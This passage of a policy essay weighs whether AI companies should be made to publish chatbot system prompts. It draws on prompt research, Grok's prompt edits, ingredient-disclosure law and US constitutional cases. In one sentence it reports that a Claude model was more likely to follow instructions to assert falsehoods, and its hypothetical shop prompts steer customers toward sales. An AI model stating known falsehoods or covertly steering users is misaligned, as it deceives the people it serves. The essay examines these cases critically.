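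The models also ranked cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as deciding which of four patients should receive an organ first. The researchers compared each ranking with the one the model gave without any information about the user. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. In five of the six models, information about the user changed the rankings more when it came from the system prompt.

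The comparison was slightly uneven because the system prompt, unlike the user's message, also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity." Some of the effect may come from this extra instruction rather than from placement in the system prompt. A different ranking is also not necessarily unfair, and Neumann and colleagues did not try to judge which rankings were right.

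The extra sentence makes the result more useful for judging what a published prompt reveals, though, because it reads like advice to be considerate, and few readers would guess that it could lead a model to disparage centrists. A published prompt might also leave out the other half of the instruction. If a company's software filled a gap in a template with facts about each user, outsiders would see the gap but not the facts.

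### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

Even people who write a prompt are poor at predicting its effects. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny (2025) asked people online to write a system prompt for a chatbot and predict the chatbot's personality. The analysis covered 15 traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and participants misjudged 11 of them. Karny measured the traits from activity inside the model, which is only a proxy for what the chatbot would say. Still, someone reading a stranger's prompt would probably do no better.

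Researchers also disagree about how reliably prompts work. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 that made claims about what prompts can achieve. It sorted the claims under eight goals, including security, stable behavior and alignment with a company's values, and found supporting and critical claims for each. On stability, for example, some papers reported that models consistently put higher-ranking instructions first, while others reported that models drifted during long conversations or sometimes followed the lower-ranking instruction more reliably.

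Neumann and colleagues conclude from this that a prompt's text is an imperfect proxy for a system's behavior. They warn of a "compliance illusion," in which a company satisfies a disclosure rule with a well-worded prompt that has little effect. They find this weakness in the U.S. guidance on federal purchases, which lets agencies ask for prompts but does not specify how to test whether they work. The EU's code of practice gives evaluators the prompt but does not require a log of changes.

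The review shows that the literature is divided, not that prompts are ineffective. The papers tested different models on different tasks, and the reviewers classified the papers' claims without estimating effect sizes. Prompts can work very well, as the hidden prompt did in Anthropic's trial with causal inference specialists.

The same instruction can also affect two models differently. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in 2026, was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. If a shop told its assistant to say falsely that every machine was in stock, one model might therefore refuse and another might comply.

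Publication lets researchers test for such differences. They can rent the same model, give it Brightwell's prompt, and ask it 200 questions about broken washing machines, then delete the line on repairers and ask the same questions again. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers is the effect of that line.

### What the text leaves out

A model's training and its system prompt together shape its behavior, and the prompt may correct the training. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found that some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened. It addressed this largely by updating the system prompt for the Claude website. If the correction is in the published part of the prompt, readers can see it, and a business that rents the same model can copy it. But the prompt doesn't show how the model behaved without the correction.

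A prompt can also reveal where training fell short. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Simon Willison compared prompts to warning signs, which often suggest that somebody once did something foolish. For example, Anthropic banned the words "genuinely" and "honestly" in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but not in the one for Opus 4.7 in April. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) presumed that the newer model no longer had the habit of using them. By September the ban was in the prompt for Fable 5.1. A reader who saw only the April deletion might have thought Anthropic had stopped caring about the problem.

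Published versions are also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses it only in some chats with web search turned off. All other chats use unpublished versions. Willison noted that the descriptions of Claude's tools are missing too, and he considers them arguably more important for using the product well. Anthropic at least says that parts are missing. A law could go further and require a one-sentence description of every unpublished block, so that readers would not mistake a gap for a change of policy.

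Prompts can change within days, so an article about one can quickly go out of date. Neumann and colleagues traced xAI's edits to one Grok prompt in July 2025. On July 9 the company removed a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It added a reworded version on July 12, and on July 15 it dropped a line that allowed vulgarity.

A dated history solves much of this problem, because readers can look up the text for a particular day. They can also spot very small edits and gradual changes in policy. For example, Willison pointed out that xAI had told Grok not to search the web when users asked about its identity, and later added the words "even when asked." Within months, Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to forbidding graphic examples. Willison searched every earlier Claude prompt on record and found that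 Fable 5.1's was the first to include web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites.

### Who would read it

A prompt of 30,000 characters is about 5,000 words, which takes roughly 20 minutes to read. Hardly anyone will spend that long before using a chatbot. Neumann and colleagues therefore suggest a short guide to the prompt's main priorities, with the full text in the settings menu. The guide would be more useful to most people, and the full text would let a few check that the company had written the guide honestly.

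A few readers already do this work for everyone else. Willison's comparisons, press reports on Grok and the audit by Lin and colleagues all depended on people willing to read dull text closely. But they mostly read the prompts of famous products, and Brightwell's might never attract a journalist. If small companies published their prompts in a standard format, a consumer group could use software to search thousands of them for phrases such as "do not recommend" and read only the suspicious ones.

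Lin and colleagues would rather have independent auditors review prompts in confidence before a product's release and give a public certificate to those that pass. Shoppers could understand a certificate at a glance, and the company's text would stay private. However, a single review before release would miss later edits, and the public would have to trust the auditor's judgment on borderline cases. If the text were published, people who disagreed with the auditor could judge it for themselves.

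### Checking that the published prompt is the real one

These benefits depend on the company publishing the prompt it actually uses. An outsider can test this by running the published prompt on the same model and comparing the answers with the live product's. Suppose the model mentions trade-ins in 4 of 200 test conversations with the published prompt, but Brightwell's site mentions them in 60 of 200. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, so the site must be using other instructions, another model or additional software.

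A match between a chatbot's behavior and its published prompt is less informative than a mismatch, because a hidden line about one politician would not affect answers about washing machines. A match is stronger evidence when the published wording is distinctive. Claude is very unlikely to have offered Willison a skateboarding axolotl in place of Sonic by chance, so the published passage on copyrighted characters was almost certainly in use, though this verified only that passage on that occasion.

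Under current practice, outsiders can only roughly check a published prompt. They can run Anthropic's published text on a Claude model through the API, but they cannot tell which chats in the Claude app use that version or what Anthropic has added to it. xAI's published record of Grok's prompts was missing text in July 2025, yet that November the Future of Life Institute credited the company with regularly releasing their full text. The institute's indicator sheet lists what companies disclose, which is easier to establish than whether the disclosure is complete.

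Comparing independent copies of a prompt can expose a fake, but a low overlap does not prove that either copy is false. Lin and colleagues found a second copy from another collection for 50 of their 88 prompts, and only 22 of these pairs overlapped by more than 70 percent. Their score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts, so it falls when one copy is much longer than the other. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, and another, which included full descriptions of the tools, had 237,000. Even if the second contained every word of the first, they would score only 60 percent.

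A company could make its record harder to falsify by publishing a digital fingerprint of every prompt, a short code that software calculates from the text. Changing even one comma produces a different code, so the company could not quietly rewrite an old version. But the fingerprint would not show that the company had ever used the text.

The strongest check would be to compare the prompt published for a given date with the exact text the model received in a random sample of that day's live conversations. An inspector would need access to the company's servers and a way to protect users' privacy. Neither Anthropic nor xAI appears to offer outsiders such a check, and the EU's code requires a company only to send the text.

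### Experiments that would show whether publication helps

No one appears to have published an experiment on whether reading a company's prompt helps people judge its chatbot. Neither Karny's study nor Anthropic's trial with specialists tested this.

Researchers could test this directly by describing a broken washing machine that is clearly cheaper to repair than to replace, and asking people what to do about it after they talk to a shopping assistant. Half would get an assistant with Brightwell's prompt and half one with a neutral prompt. Within each half, some people would see no prompt, some the full text, and some a single sentence such as "This assistant promotes the shop's offers." The researchers would count how many people in each group chose the repair.

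The experiment needs the neutral assistant. If people rejected its good advice as often as bad advice from Brightwell's assistant, disclosure would have made them more suspicious without improving their judgment. The researchers would need about 390 people in each of the six groups, or some 2,300 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 40 to 50 percent.

The effect of publication on companies is harder to measure, because their prompts change for many reasons. According to Lin and colleagues, the share of products with at least one problematic instruction fell from 67 percent in early 2025 to 19 percent that summer, then rose to 29 percent by the end of the year. Companies had no general duty to publish their prompts at the time. If a law requiring publication had taken effect that spring, its supporters could easily have credited it with the decline.

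A better study would recruit several hundred companies and randomly assign half to publish their prompts immediately and the rest to publish a year later. All the companies would give the researchers confidential copies throughout, and reviewers would score these without knowing which group a company was in. Testers posing as customers would ask every product the same questions before and after publication. If problematic lines disappeared from the published prompts but the products still steered customers, the companies had probably moved the instructions into training or undisclosed text.

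Companies that volunteered for such a study might have less to hide than those that refused. A legislature could avoid this problem by making disclosure mandatory and drawing lots to decide when each company had to comply.

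## How ingredient-disclosure laws treat secret recipes

Makers of soft drinks, perfumes and detergents guard their formulas, but the law requires them to tell buyers much of what is in the product. The Transparency Coalition, which wants AI companies to describe their training data, points out in its *FAQ* that Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every can but keeps the proportions, mixing and heating secret. If the same compromise worked for system prompts, Brightwell's customers could learn about the trade-in line while Carrow kept its ranking rules secret.

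American law draws the line between label and recipe in different places for different products:

| Product | What people can see | What a company may withhold | Who judges a secrecy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Ingredients in order of weight | Amounts, method, most individual spices and flavors | Nobody, because every company may withhold these |
| Cosmetics | Ingredients in order of weight | Amounts, method, the contents of a fragrance | The regulator, if a company wants to omit anything else |
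| Cleaning products (California) | Most ingredients, on the label or online | Amounts, method, some chemical names | The company, subject to audit |
| Workplace chemicals | Hazards and protective measures | A chemical's name and exact concentration | The company, then the regulator if someone appeals |
| Fracking fluid (most states) | The chemicals a company chooses to name | Any chemical it claims as a secret | Mostly the company |
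| Fracking fluid (Colorado) | The name of every chemical | Amounts, formulas, product names | Nobody, because names cannot be secret |

### Food and cosmetics

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Food; designation of ingredients* requires US food labels to list ingredients by their common names in descending order of weight. Ingredients that make up 2 percent or less of the product may go at the end in any order, and percentages are optional. The order reveals a little about the amounts. For example, the third ingredient can make up at most a third of the product, because the two before it each weigh at least as much. But a list of eight ingredients fits many recipes, and it leaves out temperatures, times and the order of mixing.

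Manufacturers can also group ingredients. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foods; labeling of spices, flavorings, colorings and chemical preservatives*, a company may list a sauce's eleven spices as "spice" and a blend of plant extracts as "natural flavor." It does not have to show that the blend is a secret. It must still name salt, monosodium glutamate, and onion and garlic powder. According to Trustwell's *labeling spices and spice blends*, a 2021 law made sesame the ninth major allergen, so since January 2023 companies have also had to declare sesame, even in a spice mix.

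The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can check some of the claims that food labels rely on. A supplier that describes a flavor as free of artificial ingredients must certify this in writing, and FDA inspectors may verify a sample of the certificates. The inspectors can see which ingredients the supplier used but not how much of each, and they may take only the notes they need.

These rules protect buyers from deception as well as allergic reactions. A company that adds artificial smoke flavor to a sauce may not imply that it smoked the sauce. If a strawberry dessert contains artificial strawberry flavor, the company must say so next to the name on the front of the package. Neither product would necessarily make anyone ill, but without these rules buyers could pay for something they weren't getting.

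Cosmetics labels work similarly. A company lists its ingredients in descending order of amount but may describe a perfume blend with dozens of components as "fragrance." To leave out any other ingredient, it must persuade the FDA that the ingredient is a trade secret, and the label then ends with "and other ingredients." In 2022 Congress told the FDA to write a rule requiring companies to name the allergens in their fragrances.

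### Cleaning products

The California Legislature's *Cleaning Product Right to Know Act of 2017* (2017) covers detergents, air fresheners, polishes and similar products. Its stated aims are to help people make informed purchases and to reduce harm from hazardous chemicals. A manufacturer can either name only the hazardous ingredients and fragrance allergens on the label or list all the ingredients, in which case it may group the fragrances together and say only that they include allergens. With either label, the company's website must give a fuller list with the function of each ingredient, in a machine-readable form that visitors can view without registering.

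A company can withhold an ingredient's name as a trade secret without asking permission. It must use a substitute name that is "only as generic as necessary," keep a written justification, and give it to the state attorney general on request. Some names can never be secret, including those of any ingredient on 22 official lists of hazardous chemicals, 34 specified impurities and by-products, and common fragrance allergens that make up at least 0.01 percent of the product. Companies do not have to disclose amounts or manufacturing methods.

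While the bill was pending, Reed Smith's *Introduction to SB 258* (2017) reported that one of opponents' main objections was that disclosing every ingredient would remove the incentive to invest in developing better products. OpenEvidence later made a similar argument about its prompt. The argument is less convincing for a detergent than for a prompt, because a competitor who reads the ingredient list online still has to work out the proportions and the process.

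### Workplace chemicals

Workers can obtain secrets that the public cannot. ILPI's *The OSHA Hazard Communication Standard* reproduces the current rule of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which requires suppliers to provide a safety data sheet with each hazardous chemical. Suppliers may leave out the chemical's name and exact concentration if they can support a trade-secret claim, describe the hazards, and state on the sheet that they have withheld information. The version adopted in 2024 requires suppliers that withhold a concentration to give one of 13 ranges instead, such as 10 to 30 percent. Suppliers of mixtures have until November 2027 to comply with that version.

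If a worker collapses and the doctor needs the chemical's name to treat him, the company must disclose it immediately and can ask for a confidentiality agreement later. The treating doctor or nurse decides whether there is an emergency, according to the *Chemical Hazard Communication Summary*, a NOAA training page.

In other situations, a health professional, a worker or a worker's representative can request the name in writing. The person has to explain the medical or safety need, show why information about the hazards is not enough, and agree to keep the name secret. A company that refuses has 30 days to give its reasons and its evidence that the name is a secret. The person can then take the refusal to OSHA, which can penalize the company even if the secret is genuine, as long as the need is legitimate and the person can protect the information. The rule never requires a company to reveal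 a secret manufacturing process.

OSHA's original rules were less open. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld most of the standard but made the agency reconsider its definition of a trade secret and workers' access to secrets (OSHA, 1985). The court said the definition should not cover chemical identities that are readily discoverable through reverse engineering. If a disclosure law for prompts used a similar definition, a company could not withhold instructions that its chatbot would reveal to anyone who asked.

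### Fracking fluid and the use of secrecy claims

Fracking companies inject water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. In 23 states they must report the chemicals to FracFocus, an industry-supported registry, but most states let them withhold any chemical they claim as a trade secret. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that companies withheld at least one ingredient in 79.3 percent of reports in 2014 and 87.5 percent in 2022. Most reports still named most of their ingredients, since companies typically withheld 10 to 25 percent of the entries. Companies largely decide for themselves what counts as a secret, because states provide little or no oversight.

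The same pattern appears in another chemical program that let companies make broad confidentiality claims. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that 95 percent of the notices it received about new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential, according to *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*.

Supporters of FracFocus tried to reduce secrecy by changing the disclosure form. The traditional form lists each product, such as a corrosion inhibitor, with its chemicals. A newer form lists the products and chemicals separately, so that a rival cannot tell which chemicals belong to which product. This puts the Transparency Coalition's compromise into practice by disclosing the ingredients without revealing the recipe.

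Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, used 108,137 reports to test whether the newer form reduced withholding. When the form was optional and few companies chose it, 56 percent of the reports that used it withheld an ingredient, compared with 91 percent of traditional reports. In 2016 FracFocus made it the default, though companies could still switch back. That summer, 76 percent of reports on the newer form withheld an ingredient, compared with 93 percent of traditional ones. By the end of 2018 the newer form no longer had an advantage, at 88 percent compared with 85 percent for the traditional form.

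The early results were probably better because the companies that volunteered had less to hide or cared more about openness. Anthropic and xAI also chose to publish prompts, so their experience could mislead in the same way. The study is limited because it counted a report that withheld one chemical the same as a report that withheld dozens. Companies also chose which form to use, so the comparison was not a controlled trial.

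The exception was California, where all 370 reports in the newer version of FracFocus were complete and used separate lists. The state requires companies to disclose every chemical to its regulator, even if they claim a trade secret. Separate lists may make such a requirement fairer to companies, but they did little to improve disclosure in states that left secrecy optional.

The Colorado General Assembly adopted a similar requirement in *House Bill 22-1348* (2022). Legislators said that residents had a right to know what companies put into the ground, that officials needed the information to protect water, and that disclosure would encourage less toxic alternatives. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Disclosure of chemicals used in downhole oil and gas operations*, the regulator must publish an alphabetical list of every chemical used at each well. It may not treat a chemical's name as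 a trade secret, but formulas and processes can still be protected. The public list also omits product names and amounts, so competitors learn less from it than from a food label. Horwitt (2025) compared this arrangement with food makers revealing ingredients but not recipes in *Summary of Colorado’s Experience with HB22-1348*.

Companies were slow to comply with the law. In May 2025, 21 months after it took effect, campaigners found that companies had reported chemicals for only 39 percent of their operations, according to Oldham (2025), in *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part Two*. The campaigners published their findings, the regulator sent more than a dozen warning letters, and by September the director reported about 97 percent compliance. Horwitt objected that the reports seemed to cover fracking but not drilling, which also uses chemicals. Still, for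 one site, the state's database listed 30 chemicals that were missing from FracFocus.

An official archive of prompts could be taken down, which is a reason to let outsiders such as Willison keep copies. On September 9, 2026, for example, the EPA removed several web pages about its 2016 study of fracking and drinking water, according to the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *EPA Removes Study on Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing From Website* (2026).

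### Whether labels change products or choices

The best evidence on the effects of labels comes from food. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of labels on packages, on menus and at the point of purchase. The labels cut calorie intake by 6.6 percent and fat intake by 10.6 percent, and raised vegetable intake by 13.5 percent. In response to the labels, manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3 percent and the sodium by 8.9 percent.

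The effect on trans fat is striking, but it comes from only three studies, and manufacturers were also under pressure from bad publicity and the threat of bans. The labels mostly gave nutrition information, such as calories or grams of fat, rather than lists of ingredients. The evidence therefore provides more support for a short, specific disclosure about something buyers already want to avoid than for publishing everything.

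The results suggest that labels for prompts may work mainly by changing what companies put in the prompts. Brightwell might delete its rule against outside repairers rather than print "does not recommend outside repairers" under its chat window. Its customers would then benefit even if none of them read the label. But nobody knows whether shoppers dislike biased chatbots as much as trans fat, and a company might respond by hiding the bias better.

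### Turning a prompt into a label

Someone who reads on a label that cola contains caramel color and phosphoric acid must still work out the amounts and the method. But a system prompt instruction such as "If a customer's machine is more than three years old, mention our trade-in offer" can be copied and used immediately. The text of a prompt is both the ingredient list and the recipe, so a label that protected the recipe would have to describe the instructions instead of quoting them.

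Suppose an imaginary pet-food shop called Fennick has an assistant that advises dog owners. Its prompt contains six instructions, and the shop has spent months testing the one on portions. The label might look like this:

| Instruction in the prompt | Line on the label | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Pip, Fennick's cheerful feeding adviser." | **Persona:** a character called Pip | The tone |
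| "Trust veterinary guidelines over blogs and pet forums." | **Sources preferred:** veterinary guidelines | Which sources rank lower |
| "Recommend Fennick's own food first. Mention other brands only if asked." | **Products promoted:** Fennick's own | The silence about other brands |
| "Do not discuss raw-meat diets." | **Topics restricted:** raw-meat diets | Nothing important |
| "If a dog has not eaten for 24 hours, tell the owner to call a vet." | **Safety:** refers some cases to a vet | The 24-hour limit |
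| "Use the standard energy formula, less 12 percent for indoor dogs. Round up to the next half scoop." | **Method:** company formula for portions (details withheld) | The 12 percent reduction and the rounding |

Customers would learn from the label that the assistant favors the shop's own food and will not discuss one popular diet, which are probably the two things they would most want to know. Competitors would gain almost nothing, because any competent developer would think of preferring veterinary guidelines, and the 12 percent figure, which came from the testing, would stay secret.

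But the label also hides the instruction that could do the most harm. If a dog needs 2.1 scoops a day, the assistant recommends 2.5, which is 19 percent too much, so the dog gains weight and Fennick sells more food. The line "company formula for portions" is accurate but doesn't reveal this, much as "proprietary" on a fracking report doesn't reveal what the chemical does.

California's law on cleaning products lists ingredients that can never be kept secret. A law on prompts could do the same for instructions that favor the company's own sales, suppress information about competitors, or limit safety advice. Fennick would then have to disclose its rounding instruction, unless it argued that it rounded only because half scoops are easier for owners to measure. A laboratory can test a detergent for formaldehyde, but deciding whether an instruction favors the company takes judgment, and Fennick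 would be judging its own instructions.

Someone else would therefore need to see the full instructions. The FDA's flavor inspections suggest a way to do this without exposing the recipe. An inspector could read Fennick's prompt with the figure of 12 percent blacked out and still see the rounding rule. Under a rule like the workplace one, a vet treating overweight dogs could ask for the whole formula, explain why she needed it, and promise to keep it confidential. The same right would make sense for Carrow's assistant, because a pharmacist investigating a dangerous answer might need to know how it ranked the evidence.

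### Where the comparison breaks down

The strongest objection to the comparison is that laws on chemicals mainly address physical harm. Regulators can justify forcing a company to name a carcinogen because it may make people sick, and toxicologists can estimate how much is dangerous. A system prompt instruction to recommend the shop's own dog food usually costs the customer a little money, and no one can calculate the point at which it becomes harmful.

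This weakens the comparison with detergents and fracking fluid much more than the one with food, because food labels also protect people from being misled about what they are buying. Brightwell's assistant presents itself as a helper while following sales instructions, like a sauce that tastes smoked but wasn't. A label on the chat window would serve the same purpose as the words "artificially flavored." Some prompts can also cause physical harm, for example through bad advice from Carrow's assistant.

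Food labels also list ingredients in order of weight, which gives readers a simple measure of importance. Prompts have no comparable measure. Sorting Fennick's instructions by length would put the portion formula at or near the top, but the longest instruction isn't necessarily the one that changes the most answers. The company could find out which one does by testing the lines one at a time, but it would have to repeat the tests after every edit and every new model.

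There is also no agreed vocabulary for describing instructions. California's cleaning-product act requires companies to use specified chemical dictionaries in a set order, so two manufacturers that use the same solvent give it the same name. But two companies with the same sales instruction could describe it differently, one as "promotes our products" and the other as "offers personalized recommendations." A regulator could fix a set of categories, perhaps starting with the seven topics into which Neumann and colleagues sorted real prompts, though it would also have to define terms such as "promotes."

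Even a good vocabulary for labels would miss instructions that look harmless. A label required to name excluded sources would have exposed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump. But the label for one of Grok's July instructions might have read "Style: matches the tone of the post," which would not have alarmed anyone.

One advantage of a label over the full text is that it would change less often. Fennick could rewrite its instructions every week without touching the label, as long as it kept promoting its own food and avoiding raw-meat diets, so readers would not have to sort through dozens of small edits. The slow deadlines in chemical law would not suit prompts, though. When an official hazard list changes, California gives cleaning-product companies six months to update their websites and 18 months to update their labels.

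A label makes the most sense for a long prompt with a few valuable details, like Carrow's. The pharmacists' label could say that the assistant prefers national guidelines to single trials and leave out the 1,000-patient threshold. Brightwell's label, "promotes our trade-in offer and does not recommend outside repairers", would be nearly as long as the instructions it describes, so the shop might as well publish all three sentences.

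## Whether the law can compel publication

No legislature appears to have ordered companies to publish their chatbots' system prompts. If an American legislature did, companies could challenge the law on constitutional grounds, arguing that making them reveal a trade secret takes their property without payment and that making them publish anything compels them to speak. Courts have upheld some disclosure laws against these arguments and struck down others. In Europe, a similar conflict has reached the courts through data-protection law.

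### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the rule also binds the states. It most obviously applies to land that the government needs for a road, and courts took longer to apply it to trade secrets.

In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas requirement that sellers of blended syrups print the percentage of each ingredient on the label. The maker of a blend called Mary Jane had objected that the proportions were secret. The Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods without fairly telling buyers what they are, and that a state may override a manufacturer's secrecy to promote fair dealing. Kansas required more than modern food labeling rules do, since percentages are now optional.

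*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* gave companies a better argument in 1984. To register a pesticide, a manufacturer had to send its research to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could publish much of the health and safety data and use the research in reviewing competitors' applications. The Court held that a trade secret can be property and that the government can take it by disclosing it, because its value depends on keeping others out. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning good reason to count on confidentiality when it submitted the research.

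Whether disclosure could be a taking depended on when Monsanto submitted its research. From 1972 to 1978 the pesticide statute promised to protect research that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing Monsanto's secrets from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for later research, because it submitted that research knowing that Congress had changed the terms, and it received a valuable registration in return. It also had no claim for research submitted before 1972, when the statute made no such promise. Even for research from 1972 to 1978, the Court refused to block disclosure, since Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

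In a similar dispute in 2002, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco additives. The law required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand by weight, and let officials publish the lists if that could reduce risks to health. The lead opinion weighed three factors that the Supreme Court uses for regulations that do not seize property outright: the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. The companies had long guarded their recipes, and publication could have destroyed the recipes' value. According to a passage quoted in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a state that wants to destroy valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect."

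Massachusetts had argued that the companies accepted its terms by selling cigarettes there, much as Monsanto had accepted the terms of registration. The lead opinion rejected this argument because being allowed to sell a legal product is not a special benefit from the government. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2015, when it held that federal officials could not make raisin growers give up part of their crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest.

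A more recent decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), favors the states. Oregon requires drug companies to report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases. It publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. The judges declined to treat disclosure as an automatic taking and found that none of the three factors supported the industry's challenge. One judge, Carlos Bea, reasoned that no company could reasonably expect absolute protection in Oregon because the state's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. That reasoning would matter for prompts.

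That ruling is a limited victory for disclosure. By the industry's count, drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and Oregon had published none of them. The industry challenged the exception in general, so the court did not have to decide whether publishing a particular secret would be a taking.

### What a prompt law would take

If a state gave every company with a consumer chatbot one week to publish the full text of every prompt it had used since 2024, Brightwell would have no property claim. Its three sentences on trade-ins and repairers are almost certainly not a trade secret. A company whose prompt was already widely available online would have little secrecy left to lose.

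Fennick, the imaginary pet-food shop, would have a much better claim. It spent months testing its portion formula while the law protected such secrets, and any competitor could copy the instruction the day it was published. If the formula really was a trade secret, Fennick's position would resemble Monsanto's in the middle years.

The claim would be much weaker if the law gave a year's notice and covered only prompts in use after that. Fennick could then decide whether to keep the formula in its prompt, and it could no longer claim to have expected secrecy for later versions. Notice should work better for prompts than for cigarette recipes, which may be decades old. Companies rewrite prompts every few months, so most of the text in use when the law took effect would have been written by people who knew they would have to publish it.

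But notice would not settle the matter. Fennick's 12 percent figure would still come from tests it ran before the law, and it could rely on the cigarette and raisin cases to argue that running a chatbot is not a benefit for which the state may demand a secret in return. It could also use the year to move the formula, including the instruction to round up, into ordinary software that a law on prompts would not cover.

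Even a company that wins a takings claim is normally entitled only to compensation, not to keep its information secret. A state could therefore publish Fennick's formula and pay for it, though few legislatures would want to pay thousands of companies for their prompts. Fennick would also have to prove what the formula was worth.

### When disclosure compels speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what to leave out, including facts. But courts review some compelled statements much more leniently than others.

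The most lenient standard, under which governments usually win, comes from a 1985 case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. An Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

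*Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about advertising by an electric utility, set a stricter test for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts typically apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The law must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

Whether a court classifies the required speech as commercial therefore decides many cases, as it did in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated posts in each. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company express a view on controversial subjects and not merely describe a product. It applied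 strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The court suggested that a company could disclose whether it moderated a category, without defining it, and still tell consumers something useful.

The same court has been more willing to uphold disclosure requirements about a company's own products and conduct. In the Oregon drug case, it treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under the *Central Hudson* test, without deciding whether the more lenient test applied. Judge Bea dissented in part because Oregon also made companies explain their pricing strategy, which he did not consider commercial speech.

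On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit divided California's climate disclosure laws in a similar way. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their climate-related financial risk, probably violated the First Amendment. These cases suggest, but do not prove, that a disclosure law is more likely to survive if it asks for a plain fact about the company itself than if it asks for an assessment.

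Under these precedents, Brightwell's prompt would be an easy case for compelled publication. It records what a shop told its assistant to say to customers about the shop's own offers, and it involves no public controversy. It is only three sentences long, so posting it on a website would be little burden. The state could argue that customers who mistake a sales pitch for neutral advice are being misled, the kind of harm *Zauderer* addressed.

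Political instructions are a harder case. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. If a state made xAI publish that instruction, the company could compare it to a newspaper editor's guidance to columnists and argue that the state was prying into its editorial judgment. The state could answer that xAI would only be releasing a document it already had, whereas the social media companies had to write new statements about hate speech. Whether xAI gave Grok that instruction is a matter of fact, even if the instruction is controversial. No court has had to decide between these arguments, and either could win.

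This is a problem for advocates of publication, because hidden political instructions are among their main reasons for wanting a law. A law limited to instructions that promote the company's own products would be much easier to defend, but it would not have covered any of the three Grok episodes of 2025.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The closest current legal test concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, size, and any cleaning. xAI sued over the law on December 29, 2025, and the next day posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets. The company had been voluntarily publishing Grok's prompts since May 2025, so its objection was to disclosing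 information about its training data.

In its January 2026 motion, xAI asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued. It argued that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets were trade secrets. It gave the example of legal data, where one developer might find useful material in places its competitors had overlooked. A rival that learned the source could get the same material.

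xAI then made two property arguments. The first was that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so compelled disclosure is an automatic taking that needs no weighing of factors. The second was that it would win even if the court did weigh them. It had begun investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and the law reaches back to models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agreed that this retroactive reach could strengthen the claim. But he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance requires it to reveal anything valuable.

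In its free speech claim, xAI compared the required disclosures to the social media reports at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that the law would fail even a less strict test, because consumers judge a model by how it performs and only competitors could use details of its data. It also argued that the law was too vague to obey, since the required high-level summary could be 100 words or 100 pages.

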